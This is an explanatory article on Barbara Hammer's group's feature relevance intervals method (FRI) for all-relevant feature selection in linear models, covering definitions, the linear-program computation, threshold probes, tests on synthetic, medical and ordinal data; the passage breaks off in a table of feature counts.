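# Barbara Hammer's work on feature relevance intervals and all-relevant feature selection

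## What it means for a feature to be relevant

Feature relevance intervals are a method for finding how much each input variable of a linear prediction model can matter, and how much it must matter, when many models predict equally well. Christina Göpfert, Lukas Pfannschmidt, Barbara Hammer and their colleagues, most of them at Bielefeld University in Germany, developed the method in a series of papers between 2017 and 2020. It belongs to feature selection, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which variables to keep. A common way to judge a variable is to fit one model and look at the variable's weight. The Bielefeld group instead computes the range of weights the variable can have across all linear models that are about as good as the one fitted first.

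A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a blood marker or a patient's age. A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the products and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold (the offset). The larger a weight is in absolute value, the more its feature moves the total, so practitioners often read the absolute weight as the feature's relevance to the model. This only makes sense if the features share a scale. A model that takes age in months needs a twelfth of the weight it would need for age in years to make the same predictions. *FRI* (Pfannschmidt, Göpfert et al., 2019) therefore assumes that every feature has mean zero and standard deviation one.

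### How one fitted model can mislead

A common scale does not help when two features carry the same information. *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds* (Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues, 2017; published in Neurocomputing in 2018) gives a minimal example. A dataset has the features (X1, X2, X2), where the third feature is an exact copy of the second, and the sum X1 + X2 is enough to classify the data accurately.

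The weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 5, −4) all produce that sum. Judging by the weights, the copy is useless in the first model, but in the last, X2 and its copy both matter several times more than X1. Only the weight of X1 is the same in all four. Because the models give the same output for every example, more data from the same source would not show which model is right about X2.

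Exact copies of a feature are rare, but near copies are common, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nucleus, or genes that are active together. In the talk abstract *Feature Relevance Analysis using Relevance Intervals*, Göpfert (2017) describes such features as "redundant, but not irrelevant on their own". The difference matters to someone designing a diagnostic test, who would like to know that a cheap marker can replace an expensive or invasive one. A single model that happened to put its weight on the expensive marker would not show this.

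### Relevance to the label, to a classifier and to a class of models

What should "relevant" mean, then, for X2 and its copy? The standard vocabulary comes from Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, who argued that relevance needs two degrees. Write Y for the label, the class that the model should predict, and Sj for all features except Xj. Feature Xj is strongly relevant if

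P(Y = y | Xj = xj, Sj = sj) ≠ P(Y = y | Sj = sj)

for some label y and some combination of feature values that occurs with positive probability. In words, Xj still changes the odds of the label for someone who already knows every other feature. Xj is weakly relevant if it fails this test but passes it once some of the other features are gone, that is, if the inequality holds with a subset of Sj in place of Sj. A feature that fails for every subset is irrelevant. In the example X1 is strongly relevant, while X2 and its copy are weakly relevant, since each adds nothing as long as the other is there.

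Kohavi and John tested older definitions of relevance on an example with five yes/no features. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and the label is "yes" exactly when X1 and X2 differ. No feature is informative about the label on its own, so under a definition based on single features, none is relevant. Under a definition that counts only irreplaceable features, X1 is relevant but X2 and X4 are not, although any correct rule needs one of them. With two degrees of relevance, X1 is correctly classed as strongly relevant, X2 and X4 as weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 as irrelevant.

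These definitions concern the data and involve no model. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) uses a different notion for a single classifier g. Xj is relevant to g if replacing its value in an example with a random draw from that feature's own distribution, while keeping the other values fixed, changes the output of g with a probability above zero. For the model with weights (1, 1, 0), X2 is relevant and its copy is not. This notion has no degrees of relevance because it considers only one model, so whether one feature could replace another does not arise.

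Göpfert and colleagues bring the degrees back by looking at many classifiers at once. For a class of models H, a feature is

- strongly relevant to H if it is relevant to every model in H,
- weakly relevant to H if it is relevant to at least one model in H but not to all,
- irrelevant to H if it is relevant to none.

In practice, the class of interest is Hε, which contains all models of a given type whose error rate on new data is at most some small number ε. Every model in Hε must use the strongly relevant features, but models can differ in which weakly relevant ones they use. For linear models, Göpfert and colleagues also replace the resampling test with a simpler check of whether the feature's weight differs from zero. They note that the two tests agree in many practical cases, for instance when the features contain independent, unbounded noise.

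A feature can be relevant in one sense but not in another, as short examples show.

An example from Nilsson and colleagues refutes Kohavi and John's conclusion that the best possible classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, must use all strongly relevant features. In the example, a single feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label is x/2. The feature is strongly relevant because the probability depends on it. But the probability never exceeds one half, so the Bayes classifier always predicts a negative label and does not use x.

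When only some types of model are allowed, the best one can also leave out relevant features. In an example from Kohavi and John, three yes/no features are equally likely to take either value, and the label is "yes" if X3 holds or if X1 and X2 both hold. All three features are strongly relevant. But if the only models allowed are conjunctions, such as "X1 and X3", the best one is X3 alone, with 87.5% accuracy, and adding X1 or X2 makes it worse.

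Even a feature's degree of relevance can change with the model class. Suppose the two features are a measurement Z and its square Z², and the label depends only on whether Z² exceeds 1. Each feature is redundant given the other, so both are weakly relevant to the label. But a linear classifier can apply this threshold only to Z². If no errors are allowed, Z² is strongly relevant to the class of linear models and Z is irrelevant to it.

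Conversely, a feature with no information about the label can still be useful to a model. Kohavi and John's example is a feature that always equals one, which makes it irrelevant to any label. A linear classifier without an offset can only check whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds zero. If the correct rule is X1 > 3 and X1 is always positive, this classifier puts every example in the same class when it is used with X1 alone. Adding the constant feature with weight −3 changes the check to X1 − 3 > 0, which is the correct rule.

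Göpfert and colleagues use the constant feature to argue that relevance should depend on the type of model, but the example only partly fits their own definitions. Resampling a constant returns the same constant, so the feature is irrelevant by the resampling test, even for the classifier that needs it. It is relevant by the weight test, which their method relies on, so the mismatch has little effect on the method.

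### Finding enough features or finding all of them

"Select the relevant features" can mean different tasks, depending on the definition of relevance. Nilsson and colleagues distinguished two of them, and Göpfert and colleagues added another.

The minimal-optimal problem is to find one small set of features that is enough for good prediction. For (X1, X2, X2) there are two equally good answers, X1 with X2 or X1 with the copy of X2. Nilsson and colleagues prove that if the data distribution is strictly positive, which roughly means that no combination of feature values is ruled out, the answer is unique and contains only strongly relevant features. Exact copies violate this condition because they never differ, but measurement noise usually restores it. When it holds, a simple procedure that compares the error with and without each feature finds the right set, given enough data, in time polynomial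 in the number of features.

Dropping weakly relevant features is often sensible when the only goal is prediction. Nilsson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on at most 100 simulated examples with five strongly and five weakly relevant features, and the classifiers made fewer errors when they used only the strongly relevant ones. But a biologist who wants to understand a disease needs more than the best predictors. Transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, are often present in such small amounts that their measured signal is poor, so a search for the best predictors can easily miss their genes, even though many of them play a part in cancer.

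The general all-relevant problem is to find every feature that is strongly or weakly relevant to the label. The two tasks can have very different solutions. In *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, Kursa and Rudnicki (2011) give the example of Madelon, an artificial dataset from a 2003 feature selection contest. Its features are the five coordinates of points in a five-dimensional space, fifteen linear combinations of those coordinates and several hundred irrelevant features. All twenty informative features are only weakly relevant.

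Solving the general all-relevant problem exactly is computationally intractable because weak relevance depends on whether some subset of the other features makes Xj informative. Nilsson and colleagues prove that this can be any subset by constructing, for each one, a strictly positive distribution in which Xj is informative given that subset and no other. A search that skips a subset may therefore miss the only one that makes Xj informative. With 30 features, there are 2^29 subsets to check for each feature, more than 500 million, and every added feature doubles the number. Fast algorithms exist under stronger assumptions about the data, and Nilsson and colleagues give two that work, for example, when all variables jointly follow a normal distribution.

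Göpfert and colleagues instead pose a specific all-relevant problem, in which the type of model is fixed in advance and the task is to find every feature that is relevant to at least one model in Hε. In the example with Z and Z², the answer to the general problem is both features, while the answer to the specific problem for error-free linear classifiers is only Z². The second answer would be poor for a scientist who wants to know everything connected with the label, but it is more useful to someone building a linear classifier because it leaves out features that the classifier cannot use. An approximation of the problem for linear classifiers can also be solved in polynomial time with linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem.

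Three established methods are points of comparison throughout this work. The Lasso, introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996), limits the sum of the absolute weights so that some weights become exactly zero. It tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, as Zou pointed out in a talk. The Elastic Net, from *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005), adds a penalty on the squared weights, so strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. Boruta, developed by Kursa and Rudnicki, selects every feature whose importance in a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) repeatedly exceeds the best score among randomly shuffled copies of the features.

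In the example with the copied feature, the absolute weights in (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.5) both add up to 2, so the Lasso penalty is the same for both models and the result depends on details of the software. The Elastic Net also penalizes the squared weights, which add up to 2 and 1.5, so it splits the weight evenly between the copies. With ten copies, each would get a tenth of the weight. Pfannschmidt, Jakob and colleagues (2019) warn in *Feature Relevance Determination for Ordinal Regression in the Context of Feature Redundancies* that this can hide the relevance of a large group of redundant features. Boruta avoids this problem, but its output does not distinguish indispensable features from replaceable ones.

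### The papers and their authors

The idea of a range of relevance predates the Bielefeld work on classifiers. *Valid interpretation of feature relevance for linear data mappings* (2015), which Frénay, Hofmann, Alexander Schulz, Michael Biehl and Hammer presented in December 2014, defined a minimum and a maximum relevance for each feature of a given linear mapping. *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning*, by Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues, applies the technique to learned distance measures and explains how it works. The technique considers all weights that leave the mapping's output on the given data unchanged, keeps those with the smallest sum of absolute values, and records how far each single weight can vary among them. If two features are identical, weight can shift freely between them. The technique doesn't use the labels or the error rate, so the result interprets one mapping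 already chosen.

Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and Hammer (2017) turned to classifiers in a conference paper, *Feature Relevance Bounds for Linear Classification*. The journal paper, Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2018), calls the method FeReL. The method lets the output vary as well and admits every linear classifier of similar quality. Between these two papers, *Analyzing Feature Relevance for Linear Reject Option SVM using Relevance Intervals* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2017) treated classifiers that may decline to answer.

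Pfannschmidt is the first author of the later papers. His 2019 software paper with Christina Göpfert, Ursula Neumann, Dominik Heider and Hammer presents the Python package FRI, whose name has since replaced FeReL. In *Feature Relevance Bounds for Ordinal Regression* (2019), Pfannschmidt, Jonathan Jakob, Biehl, Peter Tino and Hammer extended the method to labels that are ordered categories, such as stages of a disease. Fabian Hinder joined them for the longer journal version, which appeared in 2020 according to Bielefeld University's list of Pfannschmidt's publications. Hammer is the last author of every paper in the series, including the 2014 precursor.

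## How the relevance intervals are computed and tested

The definitions of strong and weak relevance refer to all linear models with a low error rate on new data. That error rate is unknown, so nobody can check directly which models qualify. Göpfert and colleagues instead use all models that do about as well as one fitted model on two quantities measured on the training data. They then find each feature's smallest and largest absolute weight among these models.

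### The baseline model and the set of good models

The baseline model is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to keep training examples at a distance from the boundary between the classes. Example i has feature values xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The classifier computes the score w·xᵢ − b, where w lists the weights and b is the offset, and predicts the sign of the score. Training solves this problem:

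minimise ‖w‖₁ + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i

‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i misses the required margin of 1. An example with slack below 1 is still on the correct side of the boundary, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. The constant C sets how heavily slack counts relative to the size of the weights. Göpfert and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

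Two numbers from the baseline model matter for what follows: its L1 norm, μ, and its total slack, ρ. The set of good models contains every linear model with

‖w‖₁ ≤ (1 + δ)μ and Σ ξᵢ ≤ ρ,

where δ is a small tolerance chosen by the user. The relevance interval of feature j runs from the minimum to the maximum of |wⱼ| over this set. A feature is strongly relevant if the lower end is above zero, weakly relevant if only the upper end is, and irrelevant if both are zero.

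Both limits are necessary. Without the slack limit, a model with all weights at zero would qualify. Without the norm limit, if a linear rule separates the classes perfectly, its weights and offset could be scaled up indefinitely, and the upper ends of the intervals would be infinite. Limiting the L1 norm, like the Lasso penalty, lets weight move freely between two identical features. A tight limit on the squared weights would instead force every good model to use both, and both would look strongly relevant.

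The set of good models also depends on C. FRI's *Quick start guide* includes two runs with default settings on the same 300 examples, in which a random search chose C = 0.05 and C = 32. The baseline had a norm of 3.2 and a total slack of 59.4 in the first run, and a norm of 47.7 and a total slack of 8.4 in the second. No model belongs to both sets, because a model with a norm as low as the first baseline's and slack as low as the second's would have beaten the first baseline. By default, the package divides the intervals by the L1 norm, which puts them on a common scale, but the two sets still differ.

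### An example with four points

A dataset small enough to solve by hand shows what the intervals look like. X3 is a copy of X2, and X4 takes each of its values once in each class, so it is useless for prediction. The values are not scaled to a standard deviation of one, so that the numbers stay round.

| Point | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | + |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | + |
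| C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | − |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | − |

With no slack, point A requires w₁ + w₄ − b ≥ 1 and point C requires w₁ − w₄ + b ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1. Similarly, B and D give w₂ + w₃ ≥ 1. The norm is therefore at least 2, and the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) with b = 0 achieve this. If the constant C equals 1, allowing slack does not improve the objective, because lowering w₁ by 0.1 reduces the norm by 0.1 but adds 0.1 of slack at both A and C. The baseline therefore has μ = 2 and ρ = 0.

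| Feature | Interval with δ = 0 | Interval with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | [1, 1] | [1, 1.2] |
| X2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1.2] |
| X3 | [0, 1] | [0, 1.2] |
| X4 | [0, 0] | [0, 0.067] |

With δ = 0, the method classifies all four features correctly. With δ = 0.1, the norm can rise to 2.2, and the extra 0.2 can go to any of the weights, including X4's. Giving X4 a weight of t pushes some points towards the boundary, and the other weights have to grow by 2t in total to restore the margins. This raises the norm by 3t, so t can be at most 0.2/3, or about 0.067. X4 now has a positive upper bound and would count as weakly relevant, even though it is useless.

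Setting δ to zero is a poor fix. Any model with norm at most μ and slack at most ρ is an optimal solution of the baseline problem, so the method would explore only exact ties. Near copies of a feature, unlike exact copies, usually do not produce such ties.

Suppose X3 were a slightly weaker copy of X2, with values of 0.95 and −0.95 instead of 1 and −1. (In real data the difference would come from noise, since standardising removes differences in scale.) With δ = 0, X2 would look strongly relevant and X3 irrelevant. With δ = 0.1, each could replace the other. With δ = 0.001, the default in FRI, X3 could reach a weight of only 0.04, and the weight of X2 could not fall below 0.96. X2 would still look indispensable, although a model using X3 in its place needs a norm only 2.6% larger. The tolerance δ therefore determines how close a substitute must be for the intervals to show that it can replace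 the original feature.

### Why the minimum takes one linear program and the maximum two

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves such problems in polynomial time. The absolute values in the norm limit and in |wⱼ| do not fit this form.

Göpfert and colleagues get around this by adding an unknown ŵᵢ for each feature, with the constraints wᵢ ≤ ŵᵢ and −wᵢ ≤ ŵᵢ, which together make ŵᵢ at least |wᵢ|. The norm limit becomes Σ ŵᵢ ≤ (1 + δ)μ, which is linear.

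The program minimises ŵⱼ to find the lower end of the interval. At the solution, ŵⱼ equals its lower bound |wⱼ|, so one program is enough.

Maximising ŵⱼ in the same way would fail because ŵⱼ can rise above |wⱼ|. In the four-point example with δ = 0.1, the program could leave w₄ at zero and raise ŵ₄ to 0.2, three times the correct value. Göpfert and colleagues therefore use two programs, one for each sign of the weight. One adds the constraint ŵⱼ ≤ wⱼ, which forces wⱼ to be zero or positive and ŵⱼ to equal wⱼ. The other adds ŵⱼ ≤ −wⱼ, which forces wⱼ to be zero or negative and ŵⱼ to equal −wⱼ. The larger of the two results is the upper end of the interval.

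For X2, the two programs give 1.2 and 0.1, where 0.1 comes from a model with w₂ = −0.1 and w₃ = 1.1. The correct upper end is 1.2. Theorem 3 in the 2017 preprint has "argmin" at this step, which would select 0.1, but the proof in the appendix takes the higher value, so "argmin" is a misprint.

After the baseline fit, the method solves three linear programs per feature, or 90 for a dataset with 30 features. With 500 examples, each program has 561 unknowns: two per feature, one per example and the offset. The programs are independent, so a computer with several processors can solve them in parallel.

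### What the generalisation bound justifies

Why should a limit on norm and slack pick out models that predict well on new data? Göpfert and colleagues answer with a standard bound from learning theory based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. With probability at least 1 − τ over the choice of training sample, every model in the set has an error rate on new data of at most

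ρ/n + 2(1 + δ)μR √(2 ln(2d)/n) + √(2 ln(2/τ)/n),

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and R is the largest absolute value that any feature takes. The baseline model has the same bound with δ = 0. The bound gives a reason for controlling these two quantities, since a model with no more slack and barely more weight than the baseline has nearly the same guarantee.

However, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything. With 30 features, 500 examples, standardised values no larger than 3 and a baseline norm of 5, the middle term is 2 × 5 × 3 × √(2 ln(60)/500), or about 3.8, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 740,000 examples. The derivation also has two gaps. The theorem covers models without an offset, and it assumes a norm limit fixed before anyone sees the data, whereas μ comes from the data. For datasets of the size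 used in these papers, the bound motivates the form of the limits, but evidence that the models in the set predict well has to come from tests.

### A threshold from shuffled features

In the 2018 experiments, Göpfert and colleagues counted a feature as relevant if its upper bound exceeded 0.00001. The four-point example shows the weakness of a fixed cutoff. The upper bound of X4 is 2δ/3, which even with δ = 0.001 is about 0.0007, almost 70 times the cutoff. In *Relevance Learning for Redundant Features* (2021), Pfannschmidt gives this effect of the tolerance and the limited accuracy of linear programming software as reasons for replacing the cutoff.

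The replacement, introduced with the FRI package, estimates how large the bounds of a useless feature tend to be on the data at hand. As Pfannschmidt and colleagues describe it, the procedure shuffles the values of a real feature among the examples, which breaks any connection with the label. It then computes the bounds of this "probe" with the original feature left out. Repeating this with α probes gives a sample of upper bounds with mean m and standard deviation s. The threshold comes from the prediction interval

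m ± T s √(1 + 1/α),

where T is the value of Student's t-distribution with α − 1 degrees of freedom at a chosen confidence level. If the probes' bounds roughly follow a normal distribution, the bound of another useless feature should fall inside this range. A feature whose upper bound falls outside it counts as relevant. The procedure builds a separate range for the lower bounds, and a relevant feature is strongly relevant if its lower bound falls outside that range too.

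The guide's main example has two strongly relevant, two weakly relevant and two useless features, and relaxes both limits by 0.2 instead of the default 0.001. (The papers on classification relax only the norm limit.) The useless features get upper bounds of 0.041 and 0.035, but FRI still classes them as irrelevant.

The threshold can vary between runs when there are few probes. FRI requests 20 probes by default, but in the guide's two default runs the upper threshold was 0.113 with ten probes and 0.160 with six. The other probes are probably missing because shuffling an indispensable feature can leave no model within the limits. In the four-point example, shuffling X1 can give A and C the same feature values but opposite labels, so no model has zero slack.

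### Tests on synthetic data

The main tests use artificial datasets because checking whether a method finds all relevant features requires knowing which features are relevant. The measures are precision, the share of selected features that are relevant; recall, the share of relevant features that the method selects; and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. A perfect F1 score is 1.

The 2018 paper reports tests of the method, then called FeReL, in two settings with ten random datasets each. Setting A has one strongly relevant, two weakly relevant and eleven irrelevant features, with 512 examples. Setting B has six of each kind and 256 examples. The weakly relevant features are copies. FeReL scored 1.00 in Setting A and 0.98 in Setting B, compared with 0.98 and 0.83 for the Lasso and 0.89 and 0.96 for Boruta.

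Another competitor, a linear classifier with a penalty on squared weights, scored only 0.35 and 0.80, the same as a method that selects every feature. Such a penalty rarely makes a weight exactly zero, and Göpfert and colleagues counted any weight above 0.00001 as relevant, so this comparison mostly tests the cutoff.

In their 2019 tests, Pfannschmidt and colleagues used the new threshold and five kinds of dataset, each with 30 features and 500 examples. They also compared against Ensemble Feature Selection, which combines several relevance scores, and Stability Selection, which combines results from many random resamples of the data. The table gives average F1 scores.

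| Dataset | Strong / weak / irrelevant | FRI | Boruta | Ensemble | Elastic Net | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim1 | 4 / 4 / 22 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Sim2 | 12 / 8 / 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Sim3 | 4 / 0 / 26 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Sim4 | 18 / 0 / 12 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Sim5 | 0 / 20 / 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

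FRI is the only method that does well on all five. Boruta selects no irrelevant features in Sim2 and Sim4 but misses almost a third of the relevant ones. The Elastic Net has the opposite problem and keeps many irrelevant features. Stability Selection is perfect in Sim3, where no feature is redundant, but in Sim5 it selects on average only 3.2 of the 20 redundant features.

But these datasets suit FRI because a linear rule separates the classes in all of them. FRI uses only linear models, while Boruta's random forest has to approximate a sloping boundary with many splits on single features. The results show that FRI works well when its main assumption holds.

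The F1 scores also don't measure how well FRI separates strong from weak relevance, which is the main thing it adds to Boruta. The average numbers of selected features give a rough check. In Sim1, FRI found 5.1 strongly and 3.0 weakly relevant features, when there were four of each. In Sim2, it found 12.4 and 7.0 instead of 12 and 8. So it tends to class about one weakly relevant feature as strongly relevant. The small tolerance may be part of the reason, as in the example with the slightly poorer copy.

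Pfannschmidt and Hammer (2020), in *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies*, tested how well FRI distinguishes strongly from weakly relevant features. On eight new linear datasets, its precision and recall were at least 0.99 for both kinds. They then generated data with several clusters per class, which no linear rule can separate. FRI still selected no irrelevant features and found 80% of the relevant ones, for an F1 score of 0.88. But it recognised only 16% of the strongly relevant features as such and classed many of the rest as weakly relevant.

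This failure arises partly because the test's correct answers concern relevance to the label, while FRI measures relevance to a linear model. A feature that is indispensable for predicting the label may not be indispensable to a linear model that fits poorly, and FRI's models classified only 71% of the training examples correctly. Users who want to learn about the data therefore need to check the baseline model's accuracy before relying on FRI's distinction between strong and weak relevance.

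### Tests on medical data

The relevant features are unknown for five medical datasets, so Pfannschmidt and colleagues trained a logistic regression, another linear classifier, on the features each method selected. They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

No method was best on all five datasets. FRI was best on "colposcopy", with 0.661 against 0.640 for the Elastic Net, and Stability Selection was slightly ahead on three others. On "flip", FRI reached 0.743, against 0.815 for the Elastic Net and 0.804 for Boruta. FRI selected about nine features there, while those two selected 17 and 19. Since the final classifier was linear, FRI probably missed features that linear models can use. Its model also fitted this dataset less well, with a training accuracy of 0.82 against 0.90 for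 the Elastic Net.

AUC is a poor test of all-relevant selection because redundant features add little to prediction. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, Stability Selection reached an AUC of 0.999 with about five features, while FRI reached 0.998 with about sixteen.

Göpfert and colleagues tested whether the intervals are stable on another medical dataset, which describes 147 cases of two types of adrenal tumour by 32 steroid markers. They drew 64 random training sets, each with 90% of the cases, and compared how much the upper bounds and the baseline weights varied. For most markers the standard deviations were about the same, so computing the bounds added little instability. The upper bounds varied clearly more for three markers, all of which both the baseline and FeReL treated as irrelevant. The test does not show that the baseline is stable, and the training sets overlapped heavily,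 so results from new patients could vary more.

### Running time

FRI runs in polynomial time but can be slow on larger datasets. In the 2020 comparison on linear data, it took between two and six seconds on the seven smaller datasets, which had at most 512 examples, and 201 seconds on the largest, which had 2,000 examples and 70 features. On that largest dataset, the Elastic Net took two seconds, and a new method that combines Boruta with tests of single features took 80. Pfannschmidt and Hammer conclude that FRI "does not scale to bigger data sets". Parallel processing shortens the running time without reducing the total amount of computation, and the probes require additional linear programs.

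## Variants for ordered categories, privileged information and abstaining classifiers

Computing the intervals requires only a linear baseline model and a rule for deciding which other models are equally good. Hammer's group could therefore extend the method to labels that are ordered categories, to features available only during training, and to classifiers that may decline to answer.

### Ordered categories

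Ordinal regression predicts ordered categories, such as disease severity grades or one-to-five-star product ratings, when the distances between them are unknown. Treating the ratings as unrelated classes ignores their order, while ordinary regression on the numbers 1 to 5 assumes that every step is the same size.

The model that Pfannschmidt and colleagues used in 2019 gives each example a single score, w·x, and divides the scores into l classes with thresholds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ b_(l−1). All thresholds apply to the same score, so each feature still has one weight and one relevance interval. Training tries to keep a margin of 1 on both sides of every threshold bⱼ:

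w·x ≤ bⱼ − 1 + χ for every example in class j

w·x ≥ bⱼ + 1 − ξ for every example in class j + 1

The slack χ ≥ 0 measures how far an example from the lower class lies too high, and ξ ≥ 0 measures how far an example from the upper class lies too low. An example in a middle class has both slacks because it lies between two thresholds. The baseline model minimises ½‖w‖₁ + C Σ(χ + ξ). With two classes there is one threshold, and the model is the support vector machine used for classification, apart from the factor ½.

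### One combined limit or two separate ones

In classification, a good model has to stay within one limit on the norm and another on the slack. For ordinal regression, Pfannschmidt and colleagues first define the set of good models with a single limit:

½‖w‖₁ + C Σ(χ + ξ) ≤ (1 + δ)μ

Here μ is the smallest value of the whole training objective, not just the norm of the baseline. The data and C determine μ completely, so models that tie for the optimum all have the same μ and lead to the same intervals.

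The drawback is that a model can trade norm against slack. Suppose the baseline has a norm of 4 and a total slack of 20, with C = 1 and δ = 0.1. Then μ is 22 and the limit is 24.2, so a model with the same slack could have a norm of 8.4, more than twice the baseline's. With C = 0.1 instead, the norm could rise only to 4.8. How much a 10% tolerance lets the norm grow therefore depends heavily on C.

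Separate limits on the norm and the slack avoid this. In both cases, the norm is allowed to rise to 4.4, but the slack cannot rise at all. C still influences the baseline, but it no longer determines how the norm and slack trade off against each other. However, the limits now depend on which optimal model the software returns.

The four-point example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. With the ordinal objective and C = 0.25, the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) are all optimal, with norms 2, 1 and 0 and total slacks 0, 2 and 4. Under separate limits with δ = 0, X1 is strongly relevant if the software returns the first model, weakly relevant if it returns the second and irrelevant if it returns the third. The combined limit always gives X1 the interval [0, 1]. But these ties occur only at C = 0.25, which fits the remark by Pfannschmidt and colleagues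 that they saw no large variation in practice. They recommend separate limits, and FRI's code for ordinal data with privileged information uses them.

Separate limits also allow a bound on the loss on new data, like the one for classification, but the ordinal bound is even looser. For five classes, the term that depends on the norm is ten times as large. In the earlier example with 30 features and 500 examples, that term is about 38, although the loss being bounded cannot exceed 2.

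### Explicit and implicit ordering

The model described so far compares each threshold only with the two classes next to it and adds bⱼ ≤ bⱼ₊₁ as an explicit constraint. The implicit version compares each threshold with all classes. Examples from classes 1 to j should lie below bⱼ and all others above it, so no separate ordering constraint is needed. Wei Chu and S. Sathiya Keerthi introduced both versions, but they penalised the squared weights, whereas Pfannschmidt and colleagues use the L1 norm.

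The explicit and implicit versions differ in how they treat large errors. With thresholds at 1, 3 and 5, an example from the lowest class that scores 2 is one class too high, and its slack is 2 in both versions. If it scores 6, it is three classes too high, and its slack is 6 in the explicit version but 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 in the implicit one.

Chu and Keerthi's results suggested that the implicit version would cope better with outliers. Pfannschmidt and colleagues compared the two versions on ten real datasets, using all features. They measured how many classes off each prediction was, averaged this within each class and then averaged over the classes, so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. The explicit version had the lower error on six datasets, the implicit version on two, and they tied on two.

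The two versions differed more clearly in running time. The implicit version took about twice as long on the smallest datasets and 24 times as long on the largest, which contains 1,599 red wines rated in six classes. On that dataset, the implicit version needs 7,995 slack variables and the explicit version needs 3,170. Because the implicit version was not consistently more accurate, Pfannschmidt and colleagues used the explicit version in their later experiments.

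### Tests on synthetic ordinal data

Pfannschmidt noted in his 2021 thesis defence that no comparable feature selection methods existed for ordinal regression. The group therefore built its own comparison methods for these tests by combining the ordinal model with the Lasso or Elastic Net penalty. These methods eliminate features step by step and use cross-validation to decide how many to keep.

The table shows average F1 scores over 30 runs. The 2019 data contained some noise. For the 2020 article, Pfannschmidt and colleagues tested each dataset both without noise and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the features. The 2020 FRI scores are for the explicit version.

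| Strong / weak / irrelevant | Elastic Net 2019 | FRI 2019 | Elastic Net clean | FRI clean | Elastic Net noisy | FRI noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 0 / 6 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0 / 6 / 6 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 6 / 6 / 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1 / 2 / 11 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
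| 1 / 20 / 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 1 / 20 / 20 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 10 / 20 / 10 | – | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 / 20 / 200 | – | – | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In 2019, FRI trailed only on the dataset without weakly relevant features, where it scored 0.87 against 0.91 for the Elastic Net and 0.88 for the Lasso. FRI's advantage is finding redundant features, and this dataset has none. On the same kind of data in 2020, FRI was ahead even with noise. By then the group had changed the threshold based on shuffled features, which may explain part of the improvement.

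On noisy data, FRI missed some relevant features but never selected an irrelevant one. It did worst on the dataset with one strongly relevant, 20 weakly relevant and 20 irrelevant features, where it found 84% of the relevant ones. The implicit version did almost equally well, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00, so the expected advantage on noisy data did not appear.

The largest gaps are weaker evidence for FRI than they seem, because step-by-step elimination looks for features that predict well, and keeping 20 redundant ones does little to improve prediction. In the dataset with no irrelevant features, a method that selected everything would score 1.00. The last dataset is a harder test because 200 of its 230 features are irrelevant. FRI's precision there was 0.97 without noise, and it found all 30 relevant features, while the Elastic Net stand-in found 37% of them.

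### Feature counts on real data

Nobody knows which features are relevant in the ten real datasets, so Pfannschmidt and colleagues could only compare the average number of features each method selected.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | FRI strong | FRI weak | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 205 | 71 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| Bondrate | 57 | 37 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Contact-lenses | 24 | 6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
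| Eucalyptus | 736 | 91 | 2.1 | 33.2 | 15.6 |
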